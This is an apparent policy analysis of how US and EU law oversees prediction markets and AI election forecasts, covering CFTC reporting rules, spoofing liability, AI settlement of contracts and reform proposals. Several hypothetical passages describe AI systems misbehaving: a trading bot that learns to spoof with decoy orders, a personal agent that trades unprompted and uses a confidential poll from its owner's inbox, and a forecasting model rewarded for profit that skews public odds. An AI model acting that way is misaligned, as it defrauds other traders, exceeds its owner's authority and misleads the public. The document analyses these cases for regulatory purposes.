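These checks might stop a faulty bot that tries to buy 500,000 contracts in a market with 2,000 on offer, but they wouldn't stop a working bot that raises the price of a House contract from 50 cents to 57 with a few ordinary orders. Catching the second bot is part of the exchange's duty to monitor trading. CFTC regulations require each exchange to have an automated system that can flag suspicious patterns and reconstruct the sequence of trades. The duty is the same whether a person or a program placed the orders.

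In December 2024 CFTC staff published an advisory telling exchanges, clearinghouses and brokers that the existing rules apply however they use AI, even if they buy it from an outside supplier. An exchange therefore can't excuse weak surveillance by blaming the company that sold it the model. The advisory created no new duties. It was for firms the CFTC regulates, so it did not address a private trader who connects a language model to her own Kalshi account, but the bans on fraud and manipulation still apply to her.

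### The November 2026 reporting rule

The CFTC approved a rule on data reporting for event contracts on November 23, 2026, and published a guidebook on customer account data alongside it, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Data Reporting for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The usual reporting rules for swaps suit large private deals between banks, so exchanges had relied on staff no-action letters to avoid them. Seward & Kissel counted 16 such letters since 2017 in *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*. The new rule replaces the letters and moves event contracts to the reporting system for futures if both sides pay in full up front, a condition that ordinary election contracts meet.

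*CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) gives January 29, 2027 as the rule's start date. This is the first of three deadlines described in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026). The last is 12 months after the rule's publication, or about the end of November 2027.

| Deadline | What exchanges must do |
|---|---|
| January 29, 2027 | Publish the time, size and price of each trade, and report by noon on the next business day how each contract settled and on what data source |
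| July 26, 2027 | Begin the new reports on large positions |
| About November 30, 2027 | Send the CFTC a daily file on traders' identities |

The identity files will come too late for the midterms but before the first presidential primaries of 2028. They will contain each trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer, and the name of anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least a 10% financial interest in it. Exchanges previously had to hand over identifying data only if they already kept it (Breen, *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*). The CFTC wants the information mainly to detect insider trading and wash trading. An employer field could reveal that the buyer of 5,000 contracts works for the county clerk, which Kalshi's check against federal campaign payrolls would miss.

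The listed fields do not record whether a person or a program places the orders, or which company supplies the program. If 500 customers rent the same trading bot, the CFTC will receive 500 names and addresses, with nothing to connect them unless the supplier has a stake of 10% or more in the accounts.

Exchanges can often tell more than this, because bots usually send orders through a programming interface instead of the app. CME, the largest US futures exchange, already requires traders to label electronic orders as manual or automated. But the CFTC may not get such data for event contracts. FIA (2026), the futures industry's trade association, told the agency in July that it was unclear whether the audit-trail requirements for futures would apply to these contracts.

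The position reports have a different weakness, because the CFTC proposed to require them only for positions of at least 125,000 contracts, a threshold meant to exclude nearly all retail traders. If the final rule kept that threshold, a supporter or bot that bought 10,000 contracts in a House race would be far below it, and most congressional markets are too small for anyone to reach it.

### Whose intent counts

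The bans on price manipulation and spoofing both require intent. Spoofing means placing an order while planning to cancel it before anyone can accept it, and the CFTC has said that recklessness is not enough to violate that ban. Recklessness is enough under Rule 180.1, the anti-fraud rule. The agency describes recklessness as conduct so far below ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person didn't know what she was doing.

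Intent is easier to prove when software does what its designer wanted. Michael Coscia was the first American trader convicted of spoofing. The programmer he hired to build his system testified that Coscia wanted it to act like a decoy. Other traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017.

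Prosecutors have had less success against people who only build the tools. In 2019 they tried Jitesh Thakkar, who had written software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who admitted spoofing. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and the government dropped the case.

If a machine-learning system teaches itself to spoof, there may be no programmer's testimony or instruction to place decoy orders. A court could instead attribute the system's conduct to its owner. The Commodity Exchange Act makes people and companies liable for what an agent does for them within the scope of the job, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a bot is an instrument, the court would look at its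 owner's state of mind. If it is an agent, the court would have to decide whether a language model that wrote "cancel this before anyone accepts it" in its reasoning had intended to cancel. No American court appears to have ruled on this.

### A bot that learns to place and cancel orders

Suppose a developer trains a bot to trade House contracts with profit as its only goal. Yes contracts on candidate A trade at 50 cents. The bot offers 5,000 of them for sale at 51 cents. Other traders infer that somebody has bad news about A, so they lower their prices. The bot buys 500 contracts at 47 cents, cancels its large offer, and sells the 500 at 50 cents when the price recovers. It makes $15, or $1,500 a day if it does this 100 times a day.

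A trading bot can learn to manipulate a market without being taught to. In 2020, the Japanese researcher Takanobu Mizuta had a program learn to trade in a simulated market. Mizuta had not designed it to manipulate, but it found manipulation to be the most profitable strategy.

The developer has a good defence to a spoofing charge over the first day's trading, because she didn't plan the cancellations. It weakens the longer she lets the bot run. If she has read records showing Coscia's pattern, in which small orders were filled and large ones almost never were, a jury could infer that she intended the next day's cancellations. A high cancellation rate wouldn't be enough on its own, since honest market makers cancel most of their offers as news arrives.

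Under Rule 180.1, the CFTC could instead argue that the large offers deceived other traders and that the bot's user was reckless. That argument would be fairly strong against a professional firm that knew bots can learn to spoof and never tested for it, but weak against a student who downloaded a bot and let it run, because that is careless rather than reckless.

The intent requirement gives developers a reason not to look at what their bots do. Courts reduce that incentive by treating people who suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it as if they knew it. Registered brokers and advisors must supervise trading in the accounts they handle, and the CFTC can penalise them for poor supervision without proving intent. An exchange can also close a bot's account, whatever its owner knew.

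### An agent that trades without being told to

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for its owner through the owner's accounts. Suppose a woman connects one to her trading account and asks it to monitor the Senate race. It buys 300 Yes contracts on one candidate at 62 cents each, for $186, and the candidate loses.

A trader who gives a software agent a vague instruction will probably have to bear the loss if it makes a bad trade she didn't approve. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. Exchanges also typically make customers responsible for orders sent from their accounts. This is reasonable, because whoever took the other side couldn't have known that she hadn't approved the trade. She could try to recover the money from the agent's supplier, but suppliers usually limit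 their liability, and her instruction was vague.

Suppose she works for the candidate's pollster, and the agent finds an unpublished poll in her inbox and buys before it comes out. If she had placed that order herself, she would probably have broken Rule 180.1. Because she didn't know about the trade, the CFTC would have to show that she was reckless to give one program access to both confidential polls and a trading account. That case would be plausible if she had left the agent connected after it made earlier trades she hadn't requested, and weak otherwise. Keeping the profit after she found out would look bad, but it wouldn't prove what she knew when the agent bought.

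A company that supplies a trading agent could face more legal risk than a customer who uses it. If the agent decides what to buy for thousands of customers, the company is arguably directing their accounts, which would disqualify it from the CFTC's exemption for trading advisors who give everyone the same advice.

Her ignorance might not protect her under state law either. The clause in New York's constitution that bars people with an interest in an election bet from voting doesn't mention knowledge, so she could lose her right to vote because of her agent's trade if the contract counts as a bet.

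### An exchange that publishes its market maker's model

Some exchanges, such as Kalshi, have an affiliated company that trades on them. Suppose an exchange runs an AI model that puts candidate A's chance of winning at 62%, publishes that figure next to the market price, and lets its affiliate use the model to quote prices, offering to buy at 60 cents and sell at 64. If the forecast is honest and the affiliate gets it at the same moment as everyone else, nobody has been deceived. Readers get a free forecast, and traders always have someone willing to trade with them.

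The arrangement becomes fraudulent if the exchange knowingly lets the affiliate trade on a newer forecast than the public has seen. Suppose the model's estimate falls to 55% at 9:00 and the affiliate starts selling at once, but the exchange keeps showing 62% on its website until 9:05. If readers who trust the old figure buy 20,000 contracts from the affiliate at 62 cents, the affiliate can expect to make $1,400 at their expense. Intent would not be hard to prove, because people at the company chose the delay.

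It becomes one again if the company trains the model on the affiliate's profits. The model might learn to publish slightly higher probabilities when the affiliate has contracts to sell, even if no one chose that. Still, the company would have given control of a public forecast to a system rewarded when misleading the public makes money. That danger is so obvious that recklessness would be easier to prove here than in a case against the developer of the spoofing bot.

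Exchanges, unlike ordinary traders, must also minimise conflicts of interest in their own decisions and give traders impartial access to the market. An exchange that routinely sent its affiliate the forecast early would arguably violate both duties, even if the CFTC couldn't prove fraud. PTG argued in July that affiliates also benefit from a privileged view of other traders' orders and from influence over listing and settlement, and complained that the CFTC's June proposal did not address the issue. PTG's members compete with these affiliates, but the conflict of interest it describes is real. The conflict is worst in thin markets, where the affiliate may be the only firm quoting a price. Banning affiliates from those markets could leave some races with no usable price.

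### AI that settles contracts

Kalshi's staff settle a contract by checking the outcome against the source named in its terms, and a committee reviews ambiguous cases. Polymarket's international site uses a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, and the outcome stands unless someone else disputes it within a period of two hours to two days. Holders of UMA's crypto token vote on the roughly 1.5% of proposals that are disputed. Settling thousands of small contracts with staff or token votes is expensive, so developers have tried AI. According to Kota, a single-model system from Chainlink Labs was 99.7% accurate on sports but only 84–85% on politics and cryptocurrency, while UMA's bot is about 90% accurate and costs half a cent per question.

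In Kota's experiment, three models read up to ten web sources on each of 1,189 questions, and their confidence-weighted vote was wrong on about 17% of them. Answering No every time would have been wrong on 41%. Only 80 of the questions were about elections.

Kota proposes letting AI settle a question alone only when all three models agree with high confidence, and leaving the rest to people. The models agreed this way on 47% of the questions and were wrong on 2.1% of those, about 12 questions. If AI had settled 47% of the roughly 34,000 election markets that traded in the 2026 cycle, with the same error rate, it would have paid the wrong side in about 340 of them. The true number would probably be much lower, because most election results are easy to look up and Kota used small, cheap models well behind today's best.

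The models' tendency to make the same mistakes is a more serious problem for disputed elections. If three models were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. Kota's best vote was right only 83% of the time because the models' errors were correlated, with coefficients of 0.53 to 0.69. Kota also counted Kalshi's settlements as the correct answers, so the experiment could not identify cases where the AI was right and Kalshi was wrong.

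Confident agreement about an election result can mislead. In November 2018 the Associated Press called the House race in North Carolina's Ninth District for Mark Harris, a Republican, and his opponent conceded. The AP withdrew its call after evidence emerged of illegal handling of absentee ballots. The state refused to certify the result and held a new election in 2019, which another Republican, Dan Bishop, won. Three AI models reading the news in the week after the 2018 vote would almost certainly have agreed on Harris. If an exchange had relied on that agreement to settle its contracts, a contract on Harris would have paid his backers even though he never took the seat. A contract on the Republican Party would have paid the right side, but only by luck. An exchange could avoid such errors by waiting until the result is certified or the winner takes office, but this would lock up traders'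 money for longer.

Some disputes are about which source to believe. In 2024 Venezuela's electoral authority declared that Nicolás Maduro had won the presidency, but the opposition published tally sheets showing that Edmundo González had won. Polymarket's contract named official information from Venezuela as its main source but also allowed a consensus of credible reporting. UMA's voters chose González, and traders who had relied on the official result lost their money. An AI system can read both sources, but someone still has to decide which one counts unless the contract clearly ranks them.

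### Who pays for a wrong settlement

When an exchange's AI settles a market wrongly, the traders on the losing side usually bear the loss. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a trader can sue a registered exchange over how it applied its own rules, but must prove that it acted in bad faith. Bad faith would be very hard to prove against an exchange that tested its AI, used it only for clear cases and let people appeal, even after an obvious error. It would be easier to prove if the exchange knew that its system got one question in six wrong and still let it settle a disputed race without human review. A trader might also sue for breach of contract, but exchanges' terms often make their settlement decisions final.

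An exchange that pays the wrong side and later corrects the mistake has to recover money that people may have already withdrawn, or pay both sides itself. Delaying payment in a disputed race costs less, so an AI system is most useful if it can recognise a dispute and hold the payment.

The CFTC can enforce the core principles without proving bad faith, though a fine on the exchange doesn't repay the trader. In its June proposal, the agency counted unreliable settlement as a reason to ban a contract, according to KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026). But that factor applied only to contracts that involve a listed activity such as gaming, so it wouldn't cover ordinary election contracts. The settlement reports that begin in January will cover those contracts. Gayed says the reports will show the source the exchange used, such as the Associated Press, but not necessarily whether a person or an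 AI system read it.

### Election forecasts under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027.

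An ordinary AI election forecast probably falls outside the category, which covers only systems intended to influence voters. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A news site that publishes a 62% forecast intends to inform its readers, even if some of them stay at home because the race looks settled.

| System | High-risk? |
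|---|---|
| A news site's daily AI forecast | Probably not |
| A bot that trades election contracts | Probably not |
| A campaign's internal forecast for deciding where to send volunteers | No, because voters don't see its output |
| A campaign chatbot that uses a forecast to persuade supporters of minor candidates to switch | Yes |

The campaign chatbot and the news site could use the same model. If the campaign repurposed a neutral forecasting system to persuade voters, the campaign would become the provider under the Act and take on the provider's duties. The company that built the forecaster would generally stop being responsible for that version.

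A harder case is a site that trains its model to attract clicks and finds that it forecasts closer races than the evidence supports. Nobody intended to influence the vote, so the category probably doesn't apply, even though voters would see distorted odds. European regulators would face the same problem the CFTC has with the spoofing bot, because both laws depend on a human purpose that may not exist.

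The Act's transparency rules are more likely to affect forecasters. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An automated commentary explaining why A's chance rose to 62% would need that disclosure. It is less clear whether the number alone counts as text. The Act can also apply to a US site if people in the EU use its output, so a US forecaster covering a French presidential election would have to consider these rules.

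## Proposals for changing the oversight

Most Americans oppose betting on elections and government events, according to an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Some critics of the current rules want to ban election contracts, while others want stricter federal supervision or state licences. The CFTC has proposed limits on how exchanges advertise. These proposals all concern trading. No bill or agency proposal appears to be aimed at AI election forecasts, so most ideas for regulating them extend rules for polls, credit ratings or financial benchmarks.

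### A ban on election contracts

Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Jamie Raskin have introduced a bill to ban gambling on elections, sports, war and government activity. Public Citizen wants the CFTC to prohibit contracts on geopolitical events as well as elections. The group's *CFTC Must Reject Dangerous Election Gambling Proposal* (2023) argues that such betting carries a danger of manipulation and erodes trust in elections.

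A federal ban would settle the preemption dispute over elections, because Congress would have decided the matter itself. The public would lose less information than the trading volume suggests, since poll models did at least as well as the markets until the last days of the 2026 campaign. The phrase "government activity" could do more harm because, read broadly, it covers contracts on tariffs and government shutdowns, which a business may have better reasons to buy than a contract on a Senate race.

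A ban would not stop AI forecasters from using market prices. Suppose a forecaster gives the price a weight of 0.8, and trading on candidate A moves from Kalshi to a foreign site with less trading. A foreign supporter who pushes the price there up by 10 points raises the forecast by 8 points. An American who asks a chatbot about the race then sees a distorted forecast based on a contract she is not allowed to trade, and the CFTC has little power over the person who distorted it.

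### Rules for insiders

Several bills would restrict who can trade. Heller reported in *Betting against political prediction markets* that members of Congress were far from agreeing on how broad these restrictions should be. A bill from Senators Jeff Merkley and Amy Klobuchar would bar the president, the vice president and members of Congress from trading event contracts. Representative Ritchie Torres's bill would cover many more federal officials and employees, but only when they have inside information.

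A complete ban is easier to enforce than a ban on betting with inside information, because an exchange can check a customer's name against a list without finding out what she knew. It also does little harm, since the public has little need for senators to bet. The Senate has already adopted a similar rule for senators and their staff, but Dawn's *Betting on Politics* pointed out that it left House members, executive-branch employees and the military free to bet.

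Neither bill would cover a campaign pollster or a county election clerk, the most likely insiders in an ordinary race. The Council on Foreign Relations asks Congress and the CFTC to define a new standard for insider trading in election markets, one that could include them. A simple version would bar anyone who works for a campaign or handles ballots from trading on that race. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Must Stop Prediction Market Corruption* would also require platforms to verify customers' names and ages, and have government ethics codes warn employees about these markets. POGO's *Comprehensive Legislation Can Stop Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* also calls for a broad federal law.

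These rules don't cover an insider who influences the forecast without trading. Suppose a campaign has three private polls that show candidate A two points behind, tied, and five points ahead, and releases only the one with the five-point lead. If the polling error has a standard deviation of five points, that lead implies an 84% chance of winning, while the average of all three polls, a one-point lead, implies 58%. A careful modeller discounts polls that campaigns release, but an AI forecaster that finds the poll in a news story may not.

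### Publishing large positions

The Council on Foreign Relations also wants exchanges to disclose large positions publicly, to deter manipulation and expose conflicts of interest. Polymarket's blockchain records already make some of this information public. GZERO Media's *The case against political prediction markets* describes an account that turned $87,000 into $553,000 by betting on strikes against Iran. Anyone could see those gains, but not who owned the account. Kalshi's public records show neither an account's gains nor its owner, and the identity files required by the November reporting rule will go to the CFTC, not the public.

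If public disclosure used the 125,000-contract minimum that the CFTC proposed for its own reports, a trader could spend more than $62,000 on 50-cent contracts in a House race without being disclosed. A threshold of 10% of outstanding contracts would reveal a supporter who held 2,000 out of 20,000, worth about $1,000.

Naming traders would reveal their political bets, which some people would reasonably want to keep private. It would also discourage well-informed traders who, like Théo, need to hide their orders to get a good price. An exchange could avoid both problems by publishing the share of contracts held by its largest account without naming the owner, though a manipulator could still spread purchases across friends' accounts.

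AI forecasters could also use the largest account's share of the contracts. If one account held 60% of the Yes contracts, a forecaster could cut its weight on the price from 0.8 to 0.2. If a trader then pushed the price up 10 points, the forecast would rise by two points instead of eight. This is the cheapest proposal for making AI forecasts harder to manipulate, and it doesn't require regulating the forecasters.

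The Council also recommends pressing offshore exchanges to adopt American standards. The United States has leverage over Polymarket, which needs the CFTC's approval for its American exchange, but much less over a site with no American business.

### The CFTC's staff and money

Insider rules and position reports need someone to enforce them. The CFTC's inspector general reported that the agency's staff fell from 708 to 556 during the 2025 fiscal year, when its budget was about $365 million. The advocacy group Better Markets argues that the agency has no expertise in monitoring elections (Schiffrin 2025, *Sports Betting Scandals Show the Perils of Prediction Markets*). About 34,000 election markets traded on Kalshi and Polymarket in the 2026 cycle, or about 61 for each of the 556 employees.

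The Council on Foreign Relations asks Congress to fund the CFTC adequately. Congress could do so with a fee on trading, as it does for the SEC. A fee of a tenth of a cent per contract would have raised $53 million in July 2026 if it had applied to all trading on both platforms. The actual amount would be lower because the CFTC can't charge Polymarket's international site.

The CFTC has a shortage of commissioners that more money would not fix. The law provides for five, of whom no more than three can belong to the same party. From September 2025 the agency had only one, first Caroline Pham and then, from December, Michael Selig. The Commodity Exchange Act lets the remaining members use all the commission's powers, so a single commissioner can approve a rule with no one there to dissent. If that commissioner resigned, there might be no one to ban a contract before the 90-day limit expires.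 In January 2026 Democrats on the Senate Agriculture Committee proposed an amendment to delay new CFTC powers over crypto until at least four commissioners were in office, but it failed.

The CFTC also has a trust problem. The Council reports that Donald Trump Jr. is a major investor in Polymarket, through the firm 1789 Capital, and a paid adviser to Kalshi, while his father's administration has sued nine states over their enforcement against prediction markets. This doesn't prove favouritism in any particular case, but it makes it harder for the public to believe that the CFTC would act against either company during a presidential race. A bipartisan commission would do more for public trust than a larger budget.

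### State licences and taxes

The bills in Pennsylvania, Illinois and New Jersey mainly target gambling harms and lost tax revenue. Licensing would give states control over age checks, deposit limits and self-exclusion, which the CFTC has largely left to the exchanges. In comments to the CFTC, some people asked it to raise the minimum age from 18 to 21, according to KEYT. The Bull Moose Project's *Prediction Markets: Opportunities and Issues* proposes the same age limit in federal law, with real age verification.

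High taxes could make prices less accurate. Suppose an exchange charges 2 cents a contract and a state takes half of its receipts. The exchange has to charge 4 cents to keep 2, so traders in that state have no reason to correct a pricing error smaller than 4 cents. Traders elsewhere would still correct the price if only Illinois imposed such a tax, but few people would be left to correct it if most large states did. Kalshi could afford a $1 million annual licence fee, but the fee would shut out a research market such as Iowa's.

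Licensing depends on the states winning the preemption cases, and states are still filing more of them. CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026) notes that California has now sued Kalshi as well. Licences also do little about AI forecasts, because even if a state makes an exchange block its residents, they will still be able to get the exchange's prices from a chatbot.

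### The December advertising proposal

On December 3, 2026, a day before it approved the public-interest rule, the CFTC proposed new protections for retail customers. The document is called "Regulation Customer Protection & Identification", according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026). CoinLab describes three parts:

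- requirements for clearinghouses that deal directly with retail customers, without a broker in between
- rules on marketing and on incentive programs
- better safeguards for the property that clearinghouses hold

The public will have 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, so none of it is in force.

Gayed reports that the 226-page proposal would restrict undisclosed promotions by influencers, "risk-free" trading bonuses, prices displayed like a bookmaker's odds, and credit card payments. A "risk-free" $50 trade usually means that a customer who loses gets $50 in credit, which she has to use for another trade and may also lose. The restriction on influencers is more directly relevant to elections. If an exchange pays a popular podcaster to tell listeners that candidate A "is at 62%", listeners should know who paid for the comment.

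Exchanges also pay customers and market makers to trade. In a recent advisory, CFTC staff warned that incomplete filings about these rewards could delay their review, and that a material change to a program restarts the 10-business-day review period (Finance Magnates' *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*). Rewards can improve election prices if they go to traders who keep good offers open in thinly traded House races, but rewards for volume alone encourage wash trading.

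The proposal would protect customers from misleading promotions but would not make the odds more accurate. Its marketing rules apply to exchanges and clearinghouses, so they would not directly cover an AI company. If an exchange paid a chatbot's operator to quote its prices, the CFTC could treat that as the exchange's paid promotion. The CFTC should clarify this in the final wording, since users cannot tell whether a chatbot's quotation was paid for.

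### Position limits and trading halts

In March the CFTC asked how its existing principles on position limits and surveillance should apply to prediction markets, according to PolicyRisk's *CFTC Seeks Ideas on Regulating Bets in Prediction Markets Nationwide*. A position limit caps how many contracts one trader can hold. PredictIt's $3,500 cap would have stopped Théo's $45 million bet, unless he had placed it through thousands of other people.

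The same cap would fail in a small race, because the supporter who raised a House contract's displayed price from 50 cents to 57 needed only about $2,660. A flat cap therefore mainly restrains traders in presidential markets, where prices are already hard to move. A cap set as a share of outstanding contracts would work better in small races, but it would also keep out informed traders who wanted to correct the price.

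Another idea is to stop trading while people vote. No prominent group appears to be campaigning for this, but there are similar restrictions elsewhere. American networks don't project a state's winner until its polls close, and a French law bans publishing new polls on the day before a vote and on the day itself. A halt would be meant to keep markets from showing a near-certain winner while people are still voting, and to stop officials who have seen early counts from trading on them. For a Senate race it could end when the state's polls close, but for the presidency it would have to last until Alaska finishes voting, at about 1 a.m. in New York.

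The halt would come just when market prices are most useful, and trading would continue abroad. So would AI forecasts, and a voter could still read at 4 p.m. that A had a 98% chance of winning. The government almost certainly couldn't stop those forecasts. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime to publish an editorial on election day urging people to vote a certain way. Halting trades is easier to defend in court because it restricts conduct on a licensed exchange.

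### Where ideas for regulating AI forecasts come from

| Measure | Closest existing rule | Support for applying it to election forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Publish methods and past scores | Pollsters' disclosure codes; rules for credit rating agencies | No prominent campaign, though some forecasters do it voluntarily |
| Disclose use of market prices | Standards for financial benchmarks | No prominent campaign |
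| Label automated accounts | Order labels on CME; California's 2018 law on bots | No prominent campaign |
| Separate publishing from trading | Securities rules on research | The CFTC has proposed limits on exchanges' trading affiliates, but not on forecasters |
| Outside audits | Standards for financial benchmarks | No prominent campaign |

LIBOR is the closest comparison for a forecaster that also trades. Banks around the world used this interest rate to set payments on loans and derivatives. Each morning a panel of banks estimated the rate they would pay to borrow from one another. With 16 banks, the administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. Traders whose profits depended on LIBOR asked colleagues to submit higher or lower estimates. In 2012 Barclays paid American and British authorities about $450 million to settle charges over this.

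Dropping the extreme estimates protected LIBOR against one dishonest bank but not against several acting together. An AI forecaster that takes the median of five models has the same weakness if all five rely on the same distorted market price. After the LIBOR scandal, the International Organization of Securities Commissions published 19 principles for financial benchmarks, covering conflicts of interest, published methods and audits.

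The comparison with LIBOR has limits. A false LIBOR changed what people owed, while election contracts settle on the election result. LIBOR also had no later result to check it against, but anyone can score an election forecast after the votes are counted. The comparison would be much closer if an exchange listed a contract that settled on the forecast itself, such as whether a named AI system's forecast on Friday would give candidate A more than a 60% chance of winning.

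Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had written credit ratings into their rules, so investors relied on the ratings even when they had doubts. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress told federal agencies to remove those references and required rating agencies to disclose more about their methods and past performance. Debate organisers or election officials would repeat the mistake Congress was correcting if they wrote an AI forecast into their rules.

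Polling is the best comparison for a forecaster that only publishes forecasts. American pollsters disclose their methods mostly because their profession and their clients expect it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research runs a voluntary program whose members disclose their sponsor, question wording, sample and weighting. Readers can discount a poll that doesn't disclose these details, and news organisations can refuse to report it.

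### Published methods and past scores

Publishing past scores would address overconfidence and false claims of accuracy, but forecasters can improve their average Brier score by including safe races. Suppose one forecaster covers 100 races and gives the favourite 99% in 90 safe ones and 50% in 10 close ones. If her probabilities are well calibrated, she averages 0.034. A second forecaster covers only the 10 close races and correctly identifies a 70% favourite in each. She averages 0.21, about six times worse, even though she is better at predicting the close races.

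A more useful rule would make forecasters keep a public, dated record of every probability, so that others could compare forecasters on the same races. The record should also identify the model version, because a model's score in 2026 may be a poor guide to how well its replacement forecasts in 2028. A university project could keep such a record in a spreadsheet.

Publishing a forecaster's full method could help manipulators. If a forecaster discloses that it reads the market price at 6 a.m., a manipulator can push the price up at 5:55. In a House race with little trading, that might cost her about $160. The forecaster could instead use the average price over the previous day, which would force her to hold the price up for much longer.

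A law that forced publishers to disclose methods or scores would face First Amendment objections. The Supreme Court allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial advertising, but a free election forecast is closer to political journalism. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit blocked a Maryland law that required news sites to publish details of the political advertisements they carried. Forecasts sold privately may have less protection. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to treat credit ratings as protected opinion when the agencies had given them only to a select group of investors.

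A safer option is for the CFTC to regulate the exchanges. It could allow them to display only forecasts whose publishers keep a public record. A publisher could still disclose nothing and post its forecasts elsewhere. Foreign sites and people running freely available models at home could ignore the rule, but their forecasts would not gain the credibility of appearing next to a regulated price.

### Saying whether a forecast uses market prices

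Forecasters could disclose what they would publish without the market price, to address the feedback loop between prices and forecasts. If a forecaster published 49% but would have published 40% without the price, readers and traders could then see that its other evidence disagreed with the market.

The label "Made without market prices" on an AI forecast could be unintentionally false. A developer can withhold the price from a model and block its searches of Kalshi and Polymarket, but the model may still read a local news story that quotes the odds. "Did not search prediction markets, but may have read news that quotes them" is clumsier but accurate. The developer can also run the system twice, once with those stories filtered out, and publish both results. That doubles the computing cost, which is small for a daily forecast of 35 Senate races.

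This disclosure gives readers the most for the least money of any proposed for AI. It would raise free-speech problems if the government imposed it on every publisher. News organisations and search companies could instead require it in their contracts with forecasters, which courts would not treat as compelled speech.

### Labels on automated accounts

Labels for automated accounts would help the CFTC detect spoofing and find groups of accounts that use the same software. CME's rule for futures shows that exchanges can collect this information with each order. California's bot law requires some automated accounts to identify themselves when used to deceive people about a vote or a sale, but it applies more clearly to messages than to orders on an exchange.

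Public labels on automated trading would not reliably show which trades rely on AI forecasts. A program that offers all day to buy House contracts at 49 cents and sell them at 51 would carry a label even if it used no language model. A person who asked a chatbot what to buy and then placed the order by hand would not, even though the trade was based on an AI forecast. The labels would also have to name the software's supplier for regulators to connect accounts that rely on the same model.

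The label is easy to evade, because a program can operate the exchange's ordinary app as a person would. But the free-speech objection is weak when the label goes to the exchange and the regulator, and an academic with one trading bot only has to tick a box. The CFTC's abandoned 2015 plan for automated trading was much more demanding. According to FindKnowDo (2016), it would have led to standards for developing, testing and monitoring algorithms, including regular back-testing with no set method or frequency.

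### Separating publishing from trading

A forecaster with money on a race may be tempted to skew its published forecast. How much it could gain depends on how closely traders follow the forecast. Suppose a company holds 200,000 Yes contracts on candidate A and publishes a probability three points too high. If traders give the forecast a weight of 0.33, the price rises by about one cent, and the company gains $2,000. At the weight of 0.023 that Spiro estimated for human forecasters, it gains about $140. For most companies, neither amount is worth the damage to their reputation. But if the company held 10 million contracts on a presidential race, the one-cent rise would be worth $100,000.

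The closest official proposal is the CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations*, which deals with companies that own both an exchange and a trading firm. According to Davis Polk's *Vertical integrity*, the proposal would let an exchange's affiliate trade with the company's own money only as a genuine market maker. Willkie says that before placing any orders in a session, customers would have to acknowledge a notice that the affiliate is in the market. The CFTC could extend that notice to any exchange that publishes an AI forecast, so that customers learn whether the affiliate uses the model behind the forecast.

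A complete ban on trading by forecasters would be excessive. It would stop an academic from testing a model with $100, and some readers reasonably trust forecasters more when they bet on their own numbers. Disclosure has better legal support. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could require an investment adviser to disclose that it bought shares before recommending them and sold them after the price rose. A forecaster could follow the same principle by disclosing its positions and not trading for an hour before and after each update. However, a forecaster trading anonymously on a foreign site could break either promise with little risk of detection.

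### Outside audits

An auditor can check that a published forecast is what the system produced, with no manual changes, and that staff with trading accounts couldn't see it early. These checks would catch a company that deliberately shaded its forecasts. They can't show whether 62% was the right probability for one race, so they would miss a badly designed system whose forecasts were published unaltered. Scoring the forecasts against election results would expose that problem.

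Audits are the hardest measure to justify for sites that only publish forecasts. An audit fee that Google would hardly notice could end a university project, and a government inspection of how a newspaper produced its forecast would clearly threaten press freedom. Forecasters can get much of the benefit at lower cost by depositing each probability with an independent archive before publishing it, which later proves that nobody changed the record.

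The case for oversight is stronger when an exchange displays its own forecast while its affiliate trades. The CFTC already inspects exchanges, so it could compare the timing of forecasts with the affiliate's orders without auditing newspapers. The records would show whether the affiliate regularly sold in the minutes before a forecast was lowered.
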